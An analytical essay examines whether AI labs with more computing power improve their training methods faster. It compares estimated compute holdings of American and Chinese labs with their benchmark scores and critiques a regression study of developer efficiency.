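# Evidence on whether AI labs with more compute make faster algorithmic progress

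## The question and the terms it needs

AI labs are the companies and research groups that build large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest, and well-known Chinese labs include DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). To train a model, a lab runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, adjusting the model until it predicts text or carries out tasks well. The lab can get a better model by running more operations or by finding methods that get more out of each one. Some labs can afford far more operations than others. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI.

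A lab with more computing power can train bigger models, but whether it also improves its methods faster is disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, gives the usual reasoning that more chips let a lab run more experiments, which turn up more improvements, and so "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". (Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it is one of the richer labs and the paper argues for keeping chips away from its Chinese rivals.) The opposite argument is that a lab short of chips has to economise and may gamble on radical ideas, while a lab whose training runs cost many times more has more to lose if a gamble fails. Ho sets out this argument in the Epoch AI essay but expects the richer labs to innovate faster, on admittedly limited evidence.

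A good part of the dispute is over how much faster labs with more computing power make algorithmic progress. Ten times the computing power might make progress ten times as fast, twice as fast, or 10% faster.

Forecasts in which AI systems automate AI research rely heavily on the claim. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models progress in AI software with two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts an American lead over China because of chips, partly because researchers need them to test their ideas. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, expects a nine-to-one American advantage in computing power to turn increasingly into an advantage in speed as AI improves. The same reasoning supports export controls, the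 US limits on sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Anthropic defends the controls for this reason, and David Feith, in a piece from the Hudson Institute, lists running more experiments, along with training larger models, among the benefits of having chips. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, as central to the debate over the controls. If the claim is false, export controls still limit the models that Chinese labs can train and the customers they can serve, but the American lead does not compound.

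### Compute, and what a lab does with it

*Compute* means computing power. It is measured in total operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations), operations per second, or money spent on chips. Total operations suit a single training run, operations per second suit a stock of chips, and spending is often all that a company discloses. Conversions between these units are imprecise. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run by dividing its operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. They assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of peak speed during ordinary training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Labs with the most compute are called *compute-rich*, and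 labs with roughly a tenth of that or less are called *compute-poor*.

The *final training run* is the run that produces a released model. It follows a long period of research in which the lab tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material that models write) and trains models that it never releases. *Research compute* is the compute the lab uses for that research. It excludes the final training run and the compute that serves users. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and for 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over later twelve-month periods. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

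The claim is that labs with more compute for research make faster algorithmic progress, but outsiders can usually estimate only the size of final training runs, because companies rarely disclose how they divide up the rest of their compute. A lab may use a great deal of compute searching for better methods, then release a model whose final training run used little. Anyone who looks only at that run will conclude that the lab needs very little compute, which is roughly what happened with DeepSeek in 2025.

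### Putting a number on better methods

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). The name "algorithmic progress" is still used, although Anson Ho at Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that most of the gain may come from better training data and not from cleverer algorithms.

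For a single innovation the usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, spell out how to calculate it:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the innovation, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute C and the innovation added.
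3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the innovation would need to match that second score.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

If the plain model would need five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the usual sizes. He says labs frequently find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10.

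Such a number applies only to a particular test, older method and scale. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be worth five times the compute overall, since many techniques help only in one domain. Scale can matter even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Ho's guide for Epoch AI reports the transformer's gain as 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the gain varies with scale, a claim that one lab's methods are three times as efficient as another's is shorthand for a comparison at some stated amount of compute.

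*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In an invented example, Big Lab trains a model with 100 units of compute, and Small Lab has only 10 units but uses methods three times as efficient as Big Lab's. If Big Lab's efficiency is 1, its effective compute is 100 and Small Lab's is 10 × 3 = 30. Small Lab therefore has 10 times less compute but only 3.3 times less effective compute. To match Big Lab, it would need methods ten times as efficient as Big Lab's. If both labs adopt a new technique that doubles efficiency, their effective compute rises to 200 and 60, and the ratio stays the same.

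The arithmetic can mislead when a lab uses *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model needs little training compute for its capability, so distillation looks like a gain in efficiency. But as Ho points out in the guide, it does not help a lab surpass the strongest existing model, whereas a true doubling of efficiency would.

### Capability, efficiency and speed of improvement

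The claim is about how fast a lab's efficiency grows, which is easy to confuse with how efficient the lab is today. Both are easy to confuse with how good its models are.

A lab can produce a strong model without having good algorithms if it uses enough compute. In Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor labs, Ho judges that Grok 3, a strong model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably inefficient for its size. A reader's comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are widely believed to have made up for poor algorithms with a great deal of compute. Ranking labs by the capability of their models would therefore credit xAI and Meta for their compute.

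A lab's current level of efficiency does not show how fast it is improving. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fit a statistical model to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separate the effect of training compute from progress that all developers share, and from a constant for each major developer, expressed as a multiplier on its compute. Because each constant covers the whole period, it measures a developer's level of efficiency and doesn't capture how that level changed. A lab that started behind the others and pulled ahead could have the same constant as a lab that did the reverse.

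Level and rate can differ greatly. For example, suppose Big Lab's efficiency grows fourfold every year and Small Lab's grows twofold, while their compute stays fixed at 100 and 10 units, respectively.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Lab's efficiency | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Small Lab's efficiency | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Big Lab's lead in effective compute | 3.3× | 6.7× | 13.3× |

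Small Lab improves its methods at half Big Lab's speed, but its methods remain the more efficient ones for the first 19 months. After one year they are still 1.5 times as good, even though Big Lab's lead in effective compute has already doubled. Someone who compared the labs' methods only at that point might well conclude that scarce compute makes labs more inventive. Seeing the difference in speed requires at least two measurements of each lab, some time apart.

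Most published rates can't show whether labs with more compute progress faster, because they describe the whole field. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found pools every developer in their data. In the guide for Epoch AI, Ho has since conceded that an estimate in one of the papers behind such figures assumed all labs had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, true progress could be up to nine times slower than that paper estimated.

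Even a single lab's rate of algorithmic progress mixes discovery with copying. A lab can double its efficiency in a year by inventing methods or by adopting ones that other labs invented, and a lab that starts far behind has more to adopt. The AI Futures Project holds both that compute limits algorithmic research and that methods leak between labs so readily that a big gap in them is hard to maintain. These positions are compatible because compute could determine which labs make the discoveries while leaving every lab's methods about equally good.

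### The experiment that would settle it

An ideal experiment would start with forty identical labs, with the same staff, code, data and starting methods. A lottery would give each lab a research budget of 1, 3, 10 or 30 units of compute a year. The labs could not read one another's papers, hire one another's staff or use one another's models. Every six months, the experimenter would train a model with each lab's best training recipe, using the same amount of compute for each, then repeat the test at several larger and smaller amounts, since a method's gain can depend on scale. A lab's rate of improvement is the growth in its efficiency from one test to the next. Plotting that rate against research compute would show whether labs with more compute improve faster, and by how much.

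The lottery is needed because real labs do not get their chips by chance. A lab with better methods attracts investors and buys more chips, so a large stock of compute may be the result of good methods. Rich labs can also pay for better people. Ho estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If OpenAI then improves its methods faster, the cause may be its chips or its staff.

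The labs are banned from contact so that discovery can be measured separately from copying. If Small Lab could read about each of Big Lab's findings the next day, both would improve at the same pace, and compute would seem not to matter even if Big Lab had made every discovery. For export controls, one would want to run the experiment a second time with contact allowed, because governments care about the gap that remains after copying. Both labs are tested on the same budget so that Big Lab can't win simply by training a bigger model.

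Nobody is going to do this with forty real labs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose a feasible part of it, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each one innovates. They acknowledge that checking whether an innovation still works in the largest training runs requires enough compute for such a run, which few organisations have. A trial on small budgets could show how research speed responds to compute in that range, but the relationship might change at larger budgets.

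The remaining evidence is the record of real labs, which meets none of these conditions, though we can often guess which way this biases the results. Copying between labs makes compute look less important to discovery than it is, while the flow of talent and investment to labs that are already ahead makes it look more important.

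## How much compute each lab has, and whether the largest holders lead

If research compute speeds up algorithmic progress, the labs with the most of it should eventually pull ahead. Testing this requires ranking labs by compute and by model quality. The compute ranking is much harder to make because labs rarely disclose their holdings, and the disclosures use different units: OpenAI has published its electrical power, MiniMax and Z.ai report spending, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reports chip counts.

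### The five largest American labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the most complete estimates for the big American labs. It measures compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch counts the chips a lab uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips and also use them for a lot of work unrelated to their AI labs.

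| Lab | End of 2024 (millions of H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Basis of the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Power, from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's chips times a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Power, from a rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chips times a guessed share |
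| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Chip counts at its data centres |

The last column matters because some of these estimates are much firmer than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch made each one. For OpenAI, Epoch started from the company's statement that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then calculated how many such chips that much power could run. As a check, it also converted OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million from the power calculation.

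The Anthropic figure rests on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, and Epoch widened the interval to allow for this. By power, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much compute as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and may have added most of its capacity late in the year. If it did add most of its capacity late, it had less compute for research during 2025 than the December snapshot suggests.

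Epoch has a reasonable idea of how many chips Google and Meta own but has to guess how many go to their AI labs. It estimates that DeepMind gets between 32% and 67% of Google's working chips. Its range for Meta's lab is 33% to 80%, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy". Nobody outside these companies can say whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. The xAI estimate has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed, although Epoch's documentation now gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000.

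All five labs have been adding compute quickly since then. The same documentation cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows that compute costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*), so Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, more than it spent in all of 2025. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic clearly had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 but has since closed much of the gap.

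In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites in mid-2026, but that only about 1.1 million remained for its own lab, xAI. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October. Google has not given a 2026 compute figure for DeepMind. It has said only that just over half of its AI compute would go to its cloud business.

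### The Chinese labs, and how much goes to research

MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclose their spending on compute for research and development. MiniMax reported $141 million for the year to September 2025, and Z.ai reported $216 million for the year to June 2025. Z.ai's figure covers only fees for outside computing services, not hardware it owns or leases, so its true spending is somewhat higher. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

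There is no comparable figure for DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American labs so far, and analysts disagree about how many chips DeepSeek has.

These budgets cover both research and final training runs. Denain and Wu separated the two in four steps:

1. Take the R&D compute bill for a twelve-month period.
2. List the models that the company released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model's compute some months before release.
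3. Estimate the operations in each model's training run, and convert them to dollars using a range of chip prices and of utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice).
4. Add up these costs and divide by the bill.

Denain and Wu got 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai this way. To find the error bars, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition used the same chip price and utilisation rate for every model, because they reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period. If the true utilisation was lower than they assumed, all of a company's runs cost more than estimated, so the errors don't cancel out.

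MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. Its training run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the central guess of $18 million is about 40% of everything MiniMax spent on final runs. Leaving out the Hailuo models cuts the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a little too low, because the total bill still includes research on Hailuo. The article is also inconsistent about utilisation during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The main text assumes 5 to 20% and the appendix 1 to 10%. The lower range would make that stage of training about two to five times as expensive.

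The finding that most of the money went on things other than final runs still holds. Idle chips make research's share of operations smaller than its share of spending, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on a final run, with its chips at 30% of peak speed, and $90 million on research, with its chips averaging 15%. Research then accounts for 90% of the spending and 82% of the operations.

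The split matters because the claim is about research compute, where the labs differ even more than in their final runs. Applying the percentages to the budgets gives research compute spending of roughly $4.5 billion at OpenAI, $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax. OpenAI therefore outspent Z.ai about 24 to 1 and MiniMax about 41 to 1, compared with about 18 to 1 and 15 to 1 on final runs. The exact ratios aren't reliable, given the error bars and Hailuo, but the research gap over the same period was probably even wider, because the OpenAI figure is from 2024 and its spending on R&D compute had risen to about $8 billion by 2025.

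### Compute and position on a capability index

For the second list, the Epoch Capabilities Index is convenient because it covers nearly all of these labs. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, giving more weight to harder benchmarks. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lab that trails by 7 points is about six months behind.

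| Lab | Compute at end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Best score by end of 2025 | Best score by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155 | 162 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153 | 157 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150 | 162 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 133 | 155 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 147 | 156 |
| DeepSeek | no estimate | 146 | 155 |
| Z.ai | no estimate | 144 | 152 |
| MiniMax | no estimate | no score | 148 |

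At the end of 2025, the three labs with the most compute had the three best models, in the same order. Meta had the fourth-most compute but the lowest score in the table. By August 2026, the compute and model rankings matched less closely. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, and Moonshot, a Chinese lab outside the table, had a model that scored 157, slightly above the best from Google, xAI and Meta. This was partly due to release timing. Google's best model in August was from its smaller, cheaper Flash line, and by October Google had released a much stronger one.

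The smaller Chinese labs trail the American leaders, but by less than their budgets might suggest. Z.ai's best model of June 2026 scored about as well as the American leaders had seven or eight months earlier, and MiniMax's was about a year behind. Both had been spending a few per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute. Being able to copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models helped them. The index may also overstate their models' abilities, since Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks.

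Where the two lists agree, the match is weak evidence about algorithms, because extra compute raises a lab's score even if its methods don't change. Labs whose scores don't match their compute are more informative.

### xAI, Meta and Anthropic

xAI grew quickly by building very large data centres. Colossus 1 had its first 100,000 chips running in September 2024 and a second 100,000 by about February 2025. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It scored 147, about level with OpenAI's best model at the time. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 3 points more with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth as many. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for Grok 4 to come out as the more efficient model. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay on compute-poor labs, thinks that Grok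 4, like Grok 3, was probably inefficient.

xAI had a great deal of compute and seems to have had worse methods than its rivals, which appears to count against the claim, but it may not have had much compute for *research*. At the utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training, all 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 would have needed roughly three to six months to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI had some other chips and did part of the work before the site was complete, but on these numbers its final runs must still have taken a far larger share of its compute than the tenth or so at OpenAI, which would have left much less for experiments. xAI was also young, having been founded in 2023. Grok 4 therefore shows that a large training run doesn't make up for weak methods, but it may be very weak evidence of what a large research budget would have done for xAI.

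xAI added many chips but did not take the lead. It brought the first phase of Colossus 2, with 110,000 newer Nvidia chips, online around October 2025, and a second phase of the same size by April 2026. Grok 4 had been close to the top on release, but by August 2026 xAI's best model, Grok 4.6, was 6 points, or about five months, behind the leader.

Meta is a harder case for the claim because, for whatever reason, it did not turn its compute into competitive models. At the end of 2024 its AI lab had about as much compute as Anthropic and perhaps slightly more, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s intended for its next models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 142. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April, scored 133. That was almost 12 points, or about ten months, behind Google's best model, and no better than DeepSeek's score the previous December.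 Meta also trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but used only 32,000 H100s for it and never released it.

Meta then reorganised. During 2025 it hired researchers from its rivals and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mark Zuckerberg promised the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "by far the greatest compute per researcher". The group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored 153, which cut the lag to about five months. The recovery was probably partly due to the new staff, but Epoch estimates that the lab's compute also quadrupled over 2025. Because Meta changed its staff, organisation and compute at about the same time, it isn't clear from the recovery which of them mattered.

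Anthropic competed at the top with less compute than its largest rivals. In June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the index, ranking first but effectively tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, since each score is uncertain by several points. The year before, Anthropic had spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute. Anthropic may have been better at research, or may have put a larger share of its compute into it. Epoch AI estimates that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, while OpenAI split its spending about evenly between R&D and serving users. By these estimates, the gap in R&D compute spending was smaller than the gap in total compute spending.

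Anthropic's results are only a weak test of the claim. OpenAI had between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much compute, depending on the measure, a much smaller gap than the one between OpenAI and MiniMax. If twice the compute made research 30% faster, a good year at one lab or a bad one at the other could easily hide the effect. The difference also didn't last, since by the second half of 2026 Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

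The order of the top models has changed since August. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave scores on Epoch's index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, while Fable 5.1 and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Existing models' scores can shift because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, which is a good reason to ignore gaps of a point or two. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On a separate benchmark of professional work, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and found Google's Gemini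 4 Neon much improved.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lead, with Google close behind. These three labs also had the most compute a year earlier. The order below them is less settled. On a different index in September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked Meta third, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. DeepSeek and MiniMax were not in its top seven. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

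### Why even a perfect match would not show causation

Even if the two lists had agreed exactly in every year, compute might have had no effect on the speed of research, because good models also bring in the money that buys compute.

Anthropic's history roughly follows that order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet topped the index in June 2024. That year Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute, while OpenAI spent $6.8 billion. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reached $65 billion by the end of July. The Colossus deal came in May, and Epoch AI describes Anthropic's purchases in 2026 as a response to growing demand for its models. A researcher comparing compute with capability at the end of 2026 would find Anthropic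 near the top on both measures and might credit its compute, even though some of its models were among the best before it acquired most of its chips.

xAI built Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic had the stronger models and the customers, and about a year later Anthropic was renting all of it. Something similar can happen inside one company. Google can give its chips to DeepMind, to advertising or to cloud customers, and its incentive to favour DeepMind depends on whether it thinks the lab can use them to stay competitive. Epoch AI mentions industry observers who believe that Google's confidence in DeepMind weakened in 2026. If they're right, DeepMind could lose compute because its models disappointed, which would strengthen the correlation between compute and model quality for reasons unrelated to research speed.

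The same feedback works against the Chinese labs. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Export controls limit which chips they can buy, but most of the companies could not afford to spend as much on compute as an American lab even without the controls.

Skilled researchers tend to go where the compute is, which makes it hard to separate their contribution from that of the chips. They are drawn by the compute itself as well as the higher pay, which is presumably why Zuckerberg advertised it. Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Whether the chips or the researchers cause the faster progress hardly matters for predicting which lab will be ahead, but it does matter for export controls, which take away chips and leave the researchers, at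 least at first.

Both of these effects make compute look more important than it is. The way labs enter and leave the data can make it look less important. Epoch AI's index has 2023 scores for models by the Chinese labs Baichuan and 01.AI, but nothing from either after March 2024. Labs can go missing from the index just because nobody has run enough benchmarks on their models, but some have stopped competing. If outsiders notice only labs whose effective compute (compute times efficiency) is at least 30, a lab with 100 units of compute needs an efficiency of 0.3, while a lab with 10 units needs an efficiency of 3. Outsiders would then see a few very efficient small labs and large labs of mixed efficiency. They might conclude that scarce compute makes labs inventive, even if compute and efficiency were unrelated among all the labs that ever tried. After Llama 4 fell behind, Meta could spend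 billions on another attempt. A small lab with methods that far behind would probably have dropped off both lists.

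## Measured differences in efficiency and in its rate of improvement

Comparing labs' methods requires knowing how much compute each model took and removing the effect of that compute from the model's score. Mertens and colleagues did this for 809 models. Their study is the most direct evidence on how efficient particular developers are, but it provides little evidence on how fast each one is improving. The newest evidence on the rate of improvement is the records of pretraining loss (a base model's average error in predicting unseen text) that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

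### From test scores to compute factors

The scores in the study come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues corrected the scores for guessing and estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data.) They then fitted this equation:

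log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a score of 50% and about 1 at 73%. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect measures how much models improved at a given compute between three successive release periods. The developer effect is a constant for each of ten major developers, measured against a baseline group of small developers. The model effect is whatever remains.

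A developer effect can be converted into a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing it by 0.789, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.357, and 10 to the power 0.357 is 2.3, so DeepSeek got the same scores as small developers with 2.3 times less compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of 60.5.

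The table gives all ten factors. Its ranges come from converting the study's standard errors in the same way, and they are somewhat too narrow because the conversion leaves out the uncertainty in 0.789.

| Developer | Compute factor (small developers = 1) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
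| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too wide to show whether these labs are more efficient than small developers, let alone more efficient than DeepSeek. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten major developers. The models from these three labs are also far larger than most of the others, so a small error in the 0.789 figure causes a large error in their developer effects.

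The baseline is also a bit odd, because most of the data comes from a public leaderboard where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Many of the small developers' models are presumably fine-tuned versions of Meta or Alibaba models. If so, DeepSeek's 2.3 is partly a comparison with other large companies.

By the same conversion, progress that all developers shared amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). I would read this as a rough total that doesn't show when the progress happened. The factor for the middle period is already 7.8, and it is hard to believe that the field's methods improved almost eightfold by then and stopped improving afterward.

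Mertens and colleagues find that training compute accounts for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. By their figures, training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. That would be true even if compute did not affect the speed of research, because labs also need compute to train the models.

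Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After the regression controls for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Most gaps between developers in the table are smaller than that. Comparing one DeepSeek model with one OpenAI model is therefore very weak evidence of which company has better methods, since either model could be unusually good or bad for its developer.

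### Did developers of larger models look less efficient?

The study's second regression, the part closest to the question about compute-rich labs, relates each developer's compute factor to the size of its models. Developers whose models took ten times more compute had factors 6.6 points lower, on a scale that runs from 1 to 61, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the pattern, if real, may arise because developers can experiment more often with small models.

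Errors in the compute figures could produce the same pattern. If the study overstates a developer's compute, that developer's models look larger than they were and also less efficient, because they seem to have needed more compute to reach their scores.

The size of a lab's released models is also a flawed proxy for its resources. Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest factors in the table and enter the regression as developers of small models. But Nvidia makes AI chips, and Microsoft is one of the largest buyers of them, so their research groups may have had far more compute for experiments than their released models suggest. If the regression could use research compute instead of training compute, the slope might well change sign.

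### Errors in the compute figures

The compute figures matter a great deal, and the study's figure for GPT-4.5 must be much too high. The study puts the model at 10²⁷·⁶ operations, or about 4 × 10²⁷, based on outside estimates of its size and training data. OpenAI had an estimated 390,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. At 35% of peak speed, all of them together would have needed about eleven months to perform that many operations, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

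In the regression, GPT-4.5's efficiency relative to OpenAI's other models also appears around 40 times lower than Llama 2 70B's efficiency relative to Meta's other models. Overstating GPT-4.5's compute would have this effect.

Because these estimates are shaky, Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without the 16 models that depend on them. Scale still appears to be the main driver of progress, and the best remaining model is DeepSeek V3. But they list V3's training compute as 10²⁵·⁸ operations, which is what their formula gives for 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of those parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times fewer than the study assumes.

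With that correction, V3 took only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, rather than the study's figure of about 80 times. If ten times the compute still adds 0.789, the extra compute explains roughly a quarter of the improvement between the two models, and better methods and data explain the rest. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 must also be too low, but by how much depends on how many of its other models in the sample have the same design.

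The rankings are fragile in other ways. When Mertens and colleagues restrict the regression to the 61 larger models from major developers, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek falls from about 27-fold to 1.3-fold. xAI ranks as the most efficient developer, contrary to its reputation.

### Better data, or someone else's compute?

A developer effect includes anything that raises a company's scores without raising its measured training compute. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets and teacher models among the possible causes. Microsoft, for example, trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style material that larger models had generated. Phi's measured compute excludes the compute used to train those larger models and generate the text, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency probably comes from compute that other companies paid for.

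Training data can also target a particular test. The paper repeats its analysis with a mathematics benchmark, MATH Level 5, and the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models is 186-fold, up from 41-fold in the original analysis. Some developers may have aimed at mathematics specifically, according to the paper. A company that adds thousands of mathematics practice problems to its data will look more efficient on that benchmark, whether or not its methods help with anything else.

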